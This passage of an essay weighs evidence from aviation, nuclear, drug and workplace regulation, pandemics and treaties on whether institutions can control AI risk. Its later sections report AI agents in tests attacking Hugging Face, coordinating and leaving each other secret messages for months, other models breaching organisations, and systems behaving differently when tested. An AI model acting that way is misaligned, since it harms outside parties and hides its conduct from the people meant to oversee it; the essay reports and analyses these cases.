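Airlines are the best evidence that accidents in a complex industry can become much rarer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated passengers' risk of death worldwide in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024). The table also includes figures from Barnett's earlier work.

| Period | Passenger deaths from accidents or attacks |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
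| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 in about fifty years, even as aircraft became more complex and depended more on software. Perrow counted aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, so this fall counts against reading his theory to mean that safety measures can't achieve much. It doesn't refute the claim that some accidents will always happen.

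Aviation improved in many ways at the same time. Engines became more reliable, and new instruments warned pilots when they were about to hit a mountain or another aircraft. After a collision between two airliners killed 583 people at Tenerife in 1977, airlines increasingly trained junior crew members to question their captains. Airlines also learned from anonymous reports and from independent investigators, who published the causes of crashes. Crashes into mountains became much rarer after airlines installed the terrain warnings, which suggests the warnings helped. But nobody can say how much of the total improvement came from better organisation rather than better machines.

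Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain how engineers make flight software safe. The engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, write safety requirements to prevent them, and check that the requirements cover every danger on the list. Then they check that the finished software meets the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident with a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure in this last check. The failures have come earlier, when engineers overlooked a danger or wrote inadequate requirements, as with the faulty sensor in the 737 MAX. A system can therefore cause an accident while doing exactly what its designers specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that people who work on AI often overlook this and assume that a system that works better is also safer.

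The standard for flight software is also far higher than testing alone could establish. Engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of this from testing, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. They rely instead on a detailed understanding of how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody has this understanding of systems built by machine learning. The usual methods of evaluating AI, such as random testing and red-teaming, therefore give very low confidence. The dangers of a general-purpose AI model are also difficult to list before anyone knows what people will use it for.

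They think several methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries could still help:

- Developers could analyse the dangers in detail for a few representative uses, including ordinary ones.
- They could add a guard, a simple and thoroughly checked program that watches the AI system and blocks unsafe actions. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it.
- They could build a second system independently and compare its answers with the first.
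- They could write an assurance case, which sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe and answers every doubt that reviewers raise.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built independently may still fail together. Suppose that each of two systems fails once in 1,000 uses. If their failures were unrelated, they would fail together once in a million uses. If half of each system's failures came from a shared weakness, they would fail together about once in 2,000 uses. Sagan also worried about this with nuclear backups. Because of shared weaknesses, adding more safeguards may help much less than it seems to.

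Airlines also learned from thousands of deaths. An organisation that has to prevent its first catastrophe has no earlier ones to learn from, so it depends on people to report smaller accidents and near misses.

For ordinary injuries, the claim that poor organisation causes accidents passes the first of the four tests, mainly because of Zohar's study, but the evidence for disasters consists largely of cases chosen because they ended badly. On the second test, most studies agree that organisations with better safety practices have fewer accidents, although the measured effects are modest and part of the link arises because accidents also affect safety practices. Airlines show that safety can improve much more when organisation and technology both improve. The stronger claim, that serious accidents in complex systems are inevitable, does not pass the first test because nobody has found a way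 to check it.

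## Do regulators and governments act on warnings in time?

An organisation that has grown used to a danger may need somebody outside it, usually a government, to step in. But a regulator can serve the industry it is supposed to control, a government can ignore a warning, and a country can break an agreement it has signed.

Writers on AI disagree about how well governments will handle it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that institutions eventually learned to manage every earlier technological upheaval, although he thinks treaties may be too slow for AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* asks whether institutions can act while it is still possible to intervene. Institutions can eventually learn to manage a danger and still act too late to prevent much of the harm, as happened with asbestos in Britain. The factory inspector Lucy Deane warned about asbestos dust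 in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos still kills thousands of people there every year, because the diseases it causes take decades to develop. A government that acts a century late can still prevent future asbestos deaths, but it could not undo a permanent harm.

### Regulators who serve their industry

The economist George Stigler wrote in a 1971 article that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with him, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it in the article. The usual explanation for capture is that companies have more reason than the public to influence a regulator. Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million households $2 a year and earns one company $20 million. The company will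 pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but no household will spend a day fighting it to save $2.

Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the theory and the evidence, mostly on electricity and other utilities. He found much more theory than evidence, and called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, say that this is still broadly true, though less so than it was. They distinguish between weak and strong capture. Suppose a pollution rule costs $4 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm. If lobbying weakens the rule so that it prevents only $8 billion of harm, capture is weak, because the rule is still worth having. If the rule ends up preventing only $3 billion of harm, capture is strong, because the country would be better off without it.

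Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think people diagnose capture too readily, since almost any decision benefits some company. In 1927, for example, American regulators refused to open more radio frequencies to broadcasters. Many historians saw this as a favour to existing stations, but listeners and radio manufacturers also supported it. Philip Wallach, reviewing their book, objects that Moss and Carpenter make capture very hard to prove, because they require evidence that a regulator abandoned the public interest, and people rarely agree on what that is.

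Even weak capture of a regulator may be enough to allow a rare disaster. For example, a nuclear regulator can do far more good than harm overall and still omit the one precaution that would have prevented a meltdown.

A 2005 change in US law made it possible to test whether companies can buy favourable decisions. Until then, federal law banned electric utilities from using company money for campaign contributions. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Power Play*, the ban's repeal made such contributions legal in 30 states, while the other 20 still had their own bans. Van Orden (2022) compared the two groups and found that contributions benefited the utilities financially, since their profit margins depend on state regulators. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, reviewed studies of banks and judged them consistent with regulatory capture. These findings make it more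 believable that companies can weaken safety rules, but both concern money, and neither measured accidents.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which Japan's parliament created, interviewed 1,167 people. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

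TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all electricity there. The main regulator knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific instructions. It also told power companies that they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for this. The commission that investigated the accident had to use its legal powers to obtain evidence of this exchange.

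Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it lacked the expertise to challenge the companies. TEPCO resisted new rules because they might interrupt the plant's operation or weaken its position in lawsuits. The cost of a shutdown seemed to make owners more careful in Hausman's study of American reactors, but it gave TEPCO a reason to oppose safety improvements, because the regulator might have closed reactors until the work was done.

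The Onagawa power station suggests that the regulator was not solely to blame for the Fukushima accident. Onagawa had the same regulator, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, yet it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, whereas the four worst-hit reactors at Fukushima stood at 10 metres. Onagawa's builders also came from the same culture, which weakens the commission chairman's claim that a Japanese reluctance to question authority was also to blame.

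Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable for the Fukushima accident, because a sea wall based on the forecasts available beforehand would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came. But TEPCO could also have made the generator rooms watertight or kept spare equipment on higher ground. The commission thinks the emergency measures that American regulators ordered after the attacks of September 2001 might have prevented the accident if Japan's regulator had passed them on. Fukushima is therefore good evidence that a regulator can know about a danger for years and do nothing, but weaker evidence that a better regulator would have prevented the accident.

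### Deciding before a deadline

Even a regulator that doesn't want to please an industry may make mistakes if it has to hurry. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines for sale in the United States, collect large fees from drug companies. In exchange, the FDA agreed to deadlines, and it later promised to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within ten months.

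*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline with other drugs. It first reported severe safety problems, meaning that a drug later left the market or had to carry the FDA's most serious warning, for 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. After the FDA pointed out errors in the data, the corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

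These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the result depends heavily on accurate records. If the researchers wrongly counted three of the 13 drugs and missed three problems among the other drugs, the correct rates would be 11% and 6%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Such errors are plausible, because Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings from the original study and said many were missing from the FDA's own records.

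*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a longer period and again found more safety problems with drugs approved just before a deadline. The paper suggests that hurried officials spend too little time on the last steps, such as deciding what a drug's label should warn about. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) re-examined the link with corrected data and more adjustments, and found it "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer but also knew its own records well. One obvious confounder is that worrying drugs take longer to review, so their reviews are more likely to be unfinished as the deadline approaches.

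Calendar deadlines provide a better comparison because they have nothing to do with how dangerous a drug is, although officials still choose which drugs to finish before them. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. December's share is about 20%, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly (NBER, *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs*, 2020). Drugs approved in these rushes later caused more hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths.

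Slower decisions also harm people, because the sick wait longer for drugs that work. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Haste can therefore be worthwhile overall even if it makes individual decisions worse. This depends on regulators being able to withdraw a bad drug, just as other scientists could redo a hasty protein structure.

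### What COVID-19 showed about preparedness

Governments had many warnings from earlier epidemics before COVID-19. SARS, also caused by a coronavirus, had killed nearly 800 people in 2003, and public health experts had been predicting a pandemic for years. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked countries by how well prepared they were. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, while *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* gives the average as 40.2.

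The Global Health Security Index was a poor guide to how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* points out that by June 2020 the United States and Britain were among the worst-hit countries despite their high scores, while Vietnam and New Zealand had done much better than their scores suggested. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most researchers who published tests of the index concluded that it had failed, and several found more deaths in countries it rated better prepared.

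Later results were more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of +0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55).

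Preparedness seemed to make little difference to COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic, partly because of how countries counted them. Countries with good laboratories found more of their COVID-19 deaths, and they also tended to have older populations, who were more likely to die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted for both. Before the adjustments, scores on a preparedness index made no clear difference to reported deaths after 300 days. Afterwards, each extra 10% on the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, with a plausible range from no reduction to 20%. The adjustments are reasonable, but researchers made them after the simple comparison had already looked bad for the index, so nobody could have used them in January 2020 to predict which governments would cope.

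The index mostly measured what a country had, such as laboratories and written plans, and could not measure whether leaders would use them promptly. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) concluded that too many governments then waited to see what would happen, and called February a lost month. Britain's public inquiry found in 2024 that the country had planned mainly for influenza. A 2016 exercise based on an imagined coronavirus outbreak had shown the need for contact tracing and quarantine, but the government had not prepared to do either on a large scale.

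Waiting was harmful because infections were doubling every few days. If they double every three and a half days, a week's delay means four times as many infections, and the numbers still look small when action would help most. The British inquiry's second report, published in 2025, cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, roughly half the total. This reduction is smaller than simple doubling would suggest, probably because many people had already started to stay at home.

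Recent experience of outbreaks seems to have helped some governments respond to COVID-19. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS, and South Korea had an outbreak of a related disease, MERS, in 2015. Both then reformed their systems for handling outbreaks and responded quickly in 2020. But SARS also killed 44 people in Canada, which did not respond to COVID-19 nearly as well as Taiwan.

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that governments might fail to act on warnings in time even if AI becomes powerful gradually. Some people hope that gradual progress would let societies learn from smaller accidents, notice warning signs and come to agree about the problem. Krakovna wrote that governments had these advantages with COVID-19, since they had seen earlier epidemics and had weeks of news from China and then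 Italy. Many still reacted late, while people argued about whether the disease was worse than flu. She thought governments might do even worse with AI because it would be a less familiar and more complicated problem.

She wrote this in May 2020. By December, governments had helped companies develop, test and begin distributing vaccines, which normally takes many years. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccination prevented at least 14 million deaths in its first year. Governments can evidently move very fast once they accept that a danger is real. But the virus had killed well over a million people by then, so the vaccines offer little reassurance about dangers that governments must prevent entirely.

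### Two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the first to sign, but within about two years it had secretly begun a large expansion of its weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, partly in institutes disguised as civilian research centres. Western governments became suspicious after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but had no proof. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

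The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned about CFCs in 1974. Governments signed the treaty 13 years later, but before anyone had conclusively shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Every country has since joined, and production of the chemicals the treaty covers has fallen by about 99%, though scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully until about 2066.

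A country that cheats on the ban on CFCs is much easier to catch than one that cheats on the ban on biological weapons. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and stations around the world measure them. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen since 2012. Other researchers traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a factory that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment to make weapons.

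Obeying the Montreal Protocol was also cheap. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, and the largest American producer, DuPont, stopped opposing international limits in 1986. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports official estimates that the limits would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had taken part, so the United States did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. In the example of two companies racing to AGI, by contrast, each company did better by racing whatever the other did. Poorer countries had less to gain from cutting CFCs, so richer ones paid into a fund to help them switch, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

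The availability of substitutes can't fully explain the Soviet decision. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because the United States could rely on nuclear weapons instead. The Soviet Union could have done the same. But some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the United States was secretly continuing its programme, and without inspections nobody could prove them wrong. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may think it too dangerous to comply with a treaty, even if complying costs little money.

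The two treaties differ in too many ways to show on their own how much verification mattered. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a useful third case because it also bans a weapon but has inspectors. By 2023, they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile declared by members. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme and used nerve gas again in 2017. Inspections seem to make such a ban work better, but a determined government can still evade them.

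### Inspectors sent at random

It is hard to measure whether ordinary inspections work because regulators usually inspect the most dangerous workplaces, which would have more injuries even if every visit helped. But California's workplace safety agency chose some inspections at random within hazardous industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not.

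Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

The same three researchers found almost the same effect across the United States in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), a study of a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of about 9%. The researchers calculated that inspectors could have prevented more than twice as many if they had used better predictions of where injuries would happen to choose workplaces.

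Publicity can also help. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied the federal regulator's press releases about companies whose fines exceeded a certain amount. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar, so comparing them made a good natural experiment. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry broke far fewer rules. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

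These studies show that a regulator can reduce harm without noticeably damaging the companies it regulates. But they concern hazards that an inspector can see in an afternoon, such as machines without guards and floors without railings. By contrast, a regulator at Fukushima would have had to order expensive work to prevent something that might not happen for centuries.

### Technologies that countries held back

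AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases in which people declined to develop or use a technology despite its apparent value. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by the group's founder Katja Grace, lists many of them, including human cloning, nuclear power, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight). These cases are evidence against the idea that someone will always build a technology if it is useful.

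Some cases of countries holding back a technology are less impressive than they look, because few people wanted the technology. Nobody has found a way to make much money from cloning humans, for example. Nuclear power is a better test because it is clearly valuable. Germany once got more than a quarter of its electricity from reactors, but it closed the last three in April 2023, soon after losing most of its Russian gas. Germany's restraint did not extend to neighbouring France, which continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power.

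Grace's list also includes vaccines against group A streptococcus, bacteria that kill around 500,000 people a year. After an early trial raised safety fears, an American rule obstructed research on these vaccines from 1979 until 2006. Many of these cases therefore show that governments can stop a technology, but not that they stop the right ones. A government that often blocks useful technologies may just be slow and cautious, and might react just as slowly to a new danger.

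Genetic engineering is a more hopeful case, because researchers held back out of worry about a specific danger. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied, and they resumed most of the work under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year. No known disaster followed, but we can't tell from the record whether the rules worked or the experiments were safer than people had feared.

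### Disasters that did not happen

When people act on a warning and the harm doesn't happen, it is nearly always hard to tell whether the warning was right. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to stop computers from misreading the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the work had succeeded, and others that it had been unnecessary, since countries that spent much less also had few problems. Governments rarely investigate why a disaster didn't happen, so official inquiries mostly cover failures.

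Few people notice when a regulator prevents a disaster, unless the same disaster happens in another country. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence of its safety inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, despite pressure from the company. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, mostly in countries that had approved it, but there were only 17 known cases in the United States.

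Governments would also do a good deal of harm if they acted on every warning, because some are false alarms. In 1976, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing illness. Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues (2007) examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and judged that only four were actually false alarms. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. But the cases came from published claims about overreaction, so they do not show how often warnings in general turn out to be right.

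The claim that weak regulation causes harm passes the first of the four tests for workplace injuries, because some inspections were random. For major disasters, the claim depends on case studies such as Fukushima, and Onagawa shows that a company can avoid disaster under the same weak regulator. On the second test, both inspection studies found an effect of about 9%, but researchers still disagree about drug deadlines and how common regulatory capture is. The pandemic is good evidence that governments with plans, laboratories and clear warnings can still act weeks too late, but we can't tell from the record of inquiries how often governments act in time.

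## Do these findings carry over to AI?

A factor that causes harm in garages and laboratories may not cause harm in AI. The third of the four tests is whether the same mechanism is present in AI. The fourth is whether harm that people can recover from could grow into an existential catastrophe.

A finding can fail to carry over even within one industry. In nuclear power, the cost of a shutdown seemed to make American reactor owners more careful, but it made TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, resist safety work.

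A finding from another domain therefore applies to AI only if the same mechanism operates, the people involved have about as much to gain or lose, and AI has no new feature that reverses the effect. AI companies have mostly been in TEPCO's position. As Barkett and colleagues point out, a safety evaluation can delay a release and red-teaming can block one, so caution slows companies down. A serious failure can also slow them down, as in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training.

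### AI and each home domain

| Home domain | What AI has in common with it | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Customers can't easily judge safety, and outsiders bear much of the harm | A catastrophe would also hit the company |
| Scientific races | Companies think it matters who finishes first | No public score exposes hasty safety work |
| Arms races | Governments fear falling behind | Private companies develop much of the technology |
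| Dictatorships | A few people could control something decisive | Several companies and countries still compete |
| Oil states | An industry with few workers could fund a government | Governments still need their citizens' work |
| Accident research | Complex systems, deadlines and divided responsibility | A system may behave differently when people test it |
| Regulation | The industry has most of the expertise | The technology changes within months |

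Garages in New York passed dirty cars because their customers wanted leniency. Some AI customers want leniency too, occasionally for good reasons. In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. If restrictions against hacking were the reason, Hugging Face turned to a more lenient supplier, as drivers in New York did, but in this case the leniency helped the victim of an attack defend itself.

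In structural biology, a public database scored every protein structure, so other scientists could see which ones to redo. AI companies publish results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But Barkett and colleagues note that systems have often done well on benchmarks while behaving badly in ways the benchmarks did not cover. A model built in a hurry may therefore look as good as one built carefully. This would make haste more harmful in AI than in biology, if the pressure to finish first is as strong.

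Accident research may be the closest match. Barkett and colleagues find four conditions behind disasters such as Challenger: pressure to deliver, false confidence from earlier successes, information that doesn't reach the people who decide, and outside oversight that weakens over time. They argue that the leading AI companies have all four, although none of these companies is much more than a decade old. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. An engineer can measure the damage to an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI system is a fault at all. AI companies also employ many people who study these dangers, which NASA and Boeing did not do to the same extent.

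### Differences that could change the effect

Software is easy to copy, so a single mistake can reach everybody at once, whereas a garage that is lenient in emissions tests pollutes only one neighbourhood. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. But a company can also correct or withdraw an online model for all its users on the same day, which no car manufacturer can do. The company loses this ability if it publishes the model's files, because anyone may have kept a copy.

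Fast change makes experience less useful. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so its safety record is good evidence about the next flight. AI companies replace their models every few months, and an old model's record is weaker evidence about a more capable one. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the related problem that a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects, and that by the time people do understand them, many depend on the technology.

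AI systems can also act by themselves. Unlike an O-ring, an AI system might behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Developers could detect this if they understood how the system worked inside. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz described in *AI #191* a new claim that most individual neurons in these systems have a single meaning, so researchers could label them one by one. He called this excellent news but thought the first reactions were exaggerated.

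A developer that considers only its own losses will take too much risk, even though its staff would die in an existential catastrophe along with everyone else. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by skipping a precaution, and that this adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so skipping the precaution is profitable, but this calculation leaves out everyone else who would die. The company's leaders would presumably value their own lives as well, but they might underestimate the danger or expect a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway.

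Outside scrutiny could also make AI safer than the comparisons suggest, since AI incidents can attract attention that few garages get. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive called for the details to be released so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). But outsiders often need a company's permission to examine its systems, and Barkett and colleagues think the gap between what companies can assess and what outsiders can assess is growing.

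### The case that AI is a normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that institutions can cope in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They describe this as the median outcome and do not put a probability on the alternatives.

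They first argue that AI's effects arrive slowly, because a new method has little effect until somebody builds a product with it and organisations change how they work. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The developer had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Such failures make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require caution too.

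Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom are extremely common. Their examples include American clothing factories, meatpackers, mines and steamboats. Companies in these industries saved money on safety, and workers and customers, who could not easily judge the danger, were harmed. They say the races ended when regulators made companies bear the cost through inspections, liability or labelling.

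Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety explains much of the difference, though with so few companies it is hard to rule out better technology or richer owners. They also discuss a failure, in which social media companies copied TikTok's addictive recommendations and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to an algorithm than a crash to a car. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

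They worry less about competition between countries, because a country that lets its companies be careless will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't address the findings on military rivalry.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI system with dangerous goals would get far. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early. Researchers have already observed some deception by AI systems, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and limits on access or automatic shut-offs can help even if the model is deceptive.

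The history Narayanan and Kapoor cite is better evidence that governments eventually control a danger than that they control it in time. Exploding boilers on American steamboats had killed about 2,500 people by 1848, and Congress did not create an effective inspection system until 1852. The journalist Derek Thompson, restating Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, lists "an early period of safety chaos" among the normal features of a new technology. A society can learn from such a period only if it survives. They acknowledge some exceptions, including adoption too fast for regulators and a company so powerful that its failure "might take down civilization with it".

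### Replies to the argument

Thompson agrees with them about jobs but not about danger. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), their response to him, says that he based his view of jobs on unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable to AI. If he is right, governments still need their citizens' work, and the mechanism from the oil states has not yet appeared. But Thompson thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because even developers don't know in advance what their systems will be able to do, and he suggests that governments may have to keep some products off the market.

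Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such bans would need increasingly strict enforcement, because the main techniques are well known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They prefer resilience, or defences that limit harm whatever its source, such as better security for hospitals and checks on orders for synthetic biological material. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download many of them, and defenders used them to make software safer.

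They concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption gives little protection against misuse. They also concede that governments' work on resilience has so far been "underwhelming", which is a problem for an argument that relies on ordinary policymaking.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blog post, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI could bring enormous changes. The main dispute is over this second claim. Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, and that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. If they are right, the history of other technologies is a good guide to AI, but if AI could become far more capable than any group of people, no earlier technology is a close comparison.

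Acting on the wrong view could do harm. Defending against superintelligence might mean restricting advanced AI to a few closely controlled organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that this would concentrate power and leave everybody else with weaker defences.

Makrehchi proposes several tests of whether AI is still behaving like earlier technologies. One is whether audits, red-teaming and incident reports reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight. Another is whether AI systems begin to improve their own training without human supervision.

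### The test incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the main system was a research prototype the company never meant to release, and that the systems under test lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Harsh Shivam (2026) reported in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had coordinated across separate test runs. Emily Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that the agents had been leaving each other messages for months.

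OpenAI was also slow to realise what had happened. According to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked for some login credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been.

Parts of this resemble accidents in other industries. If nobody at OpenAI had seen the messages, the problem resembled Three Mile Island, where operators could not tell what the reactor was doing. If people had seen them and thought them harmless, it was more like the O-ring damage on the space shuttle. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Similar failures at two companies suggest a weakness in how the industry runs tests, rather than one careless team.

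Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The incident is some evidence against this, because OpenAI had not deployed the prototype. But it supports their case for resilience, because ordinary security work had cancelled credentials and cut off some of the access before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

OpenAI responded more openly than many others have after accidents. About six weeks after the attack, it published two technical reports, which Jeremy Kahn (2026) discussed in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. It also had outside advisers check its main findings. The Soviet government, by contrast, lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

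However, OpenAI still sets its own safety standards and judges whether it has met them. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement with the approval of the 737 MAX, when Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. When Platformer asked OpenAI about its "Critical" standard after the attack, the company did not reply. In October 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Whether the dismissals will discourage others from giving warnings depends on the reasons for them.

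### Broken promises and pauses

If AI companies are in a priority race, we would expect them to abandon promises that would hold them back while rivals are close. Anthropic abandoned such a promise in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

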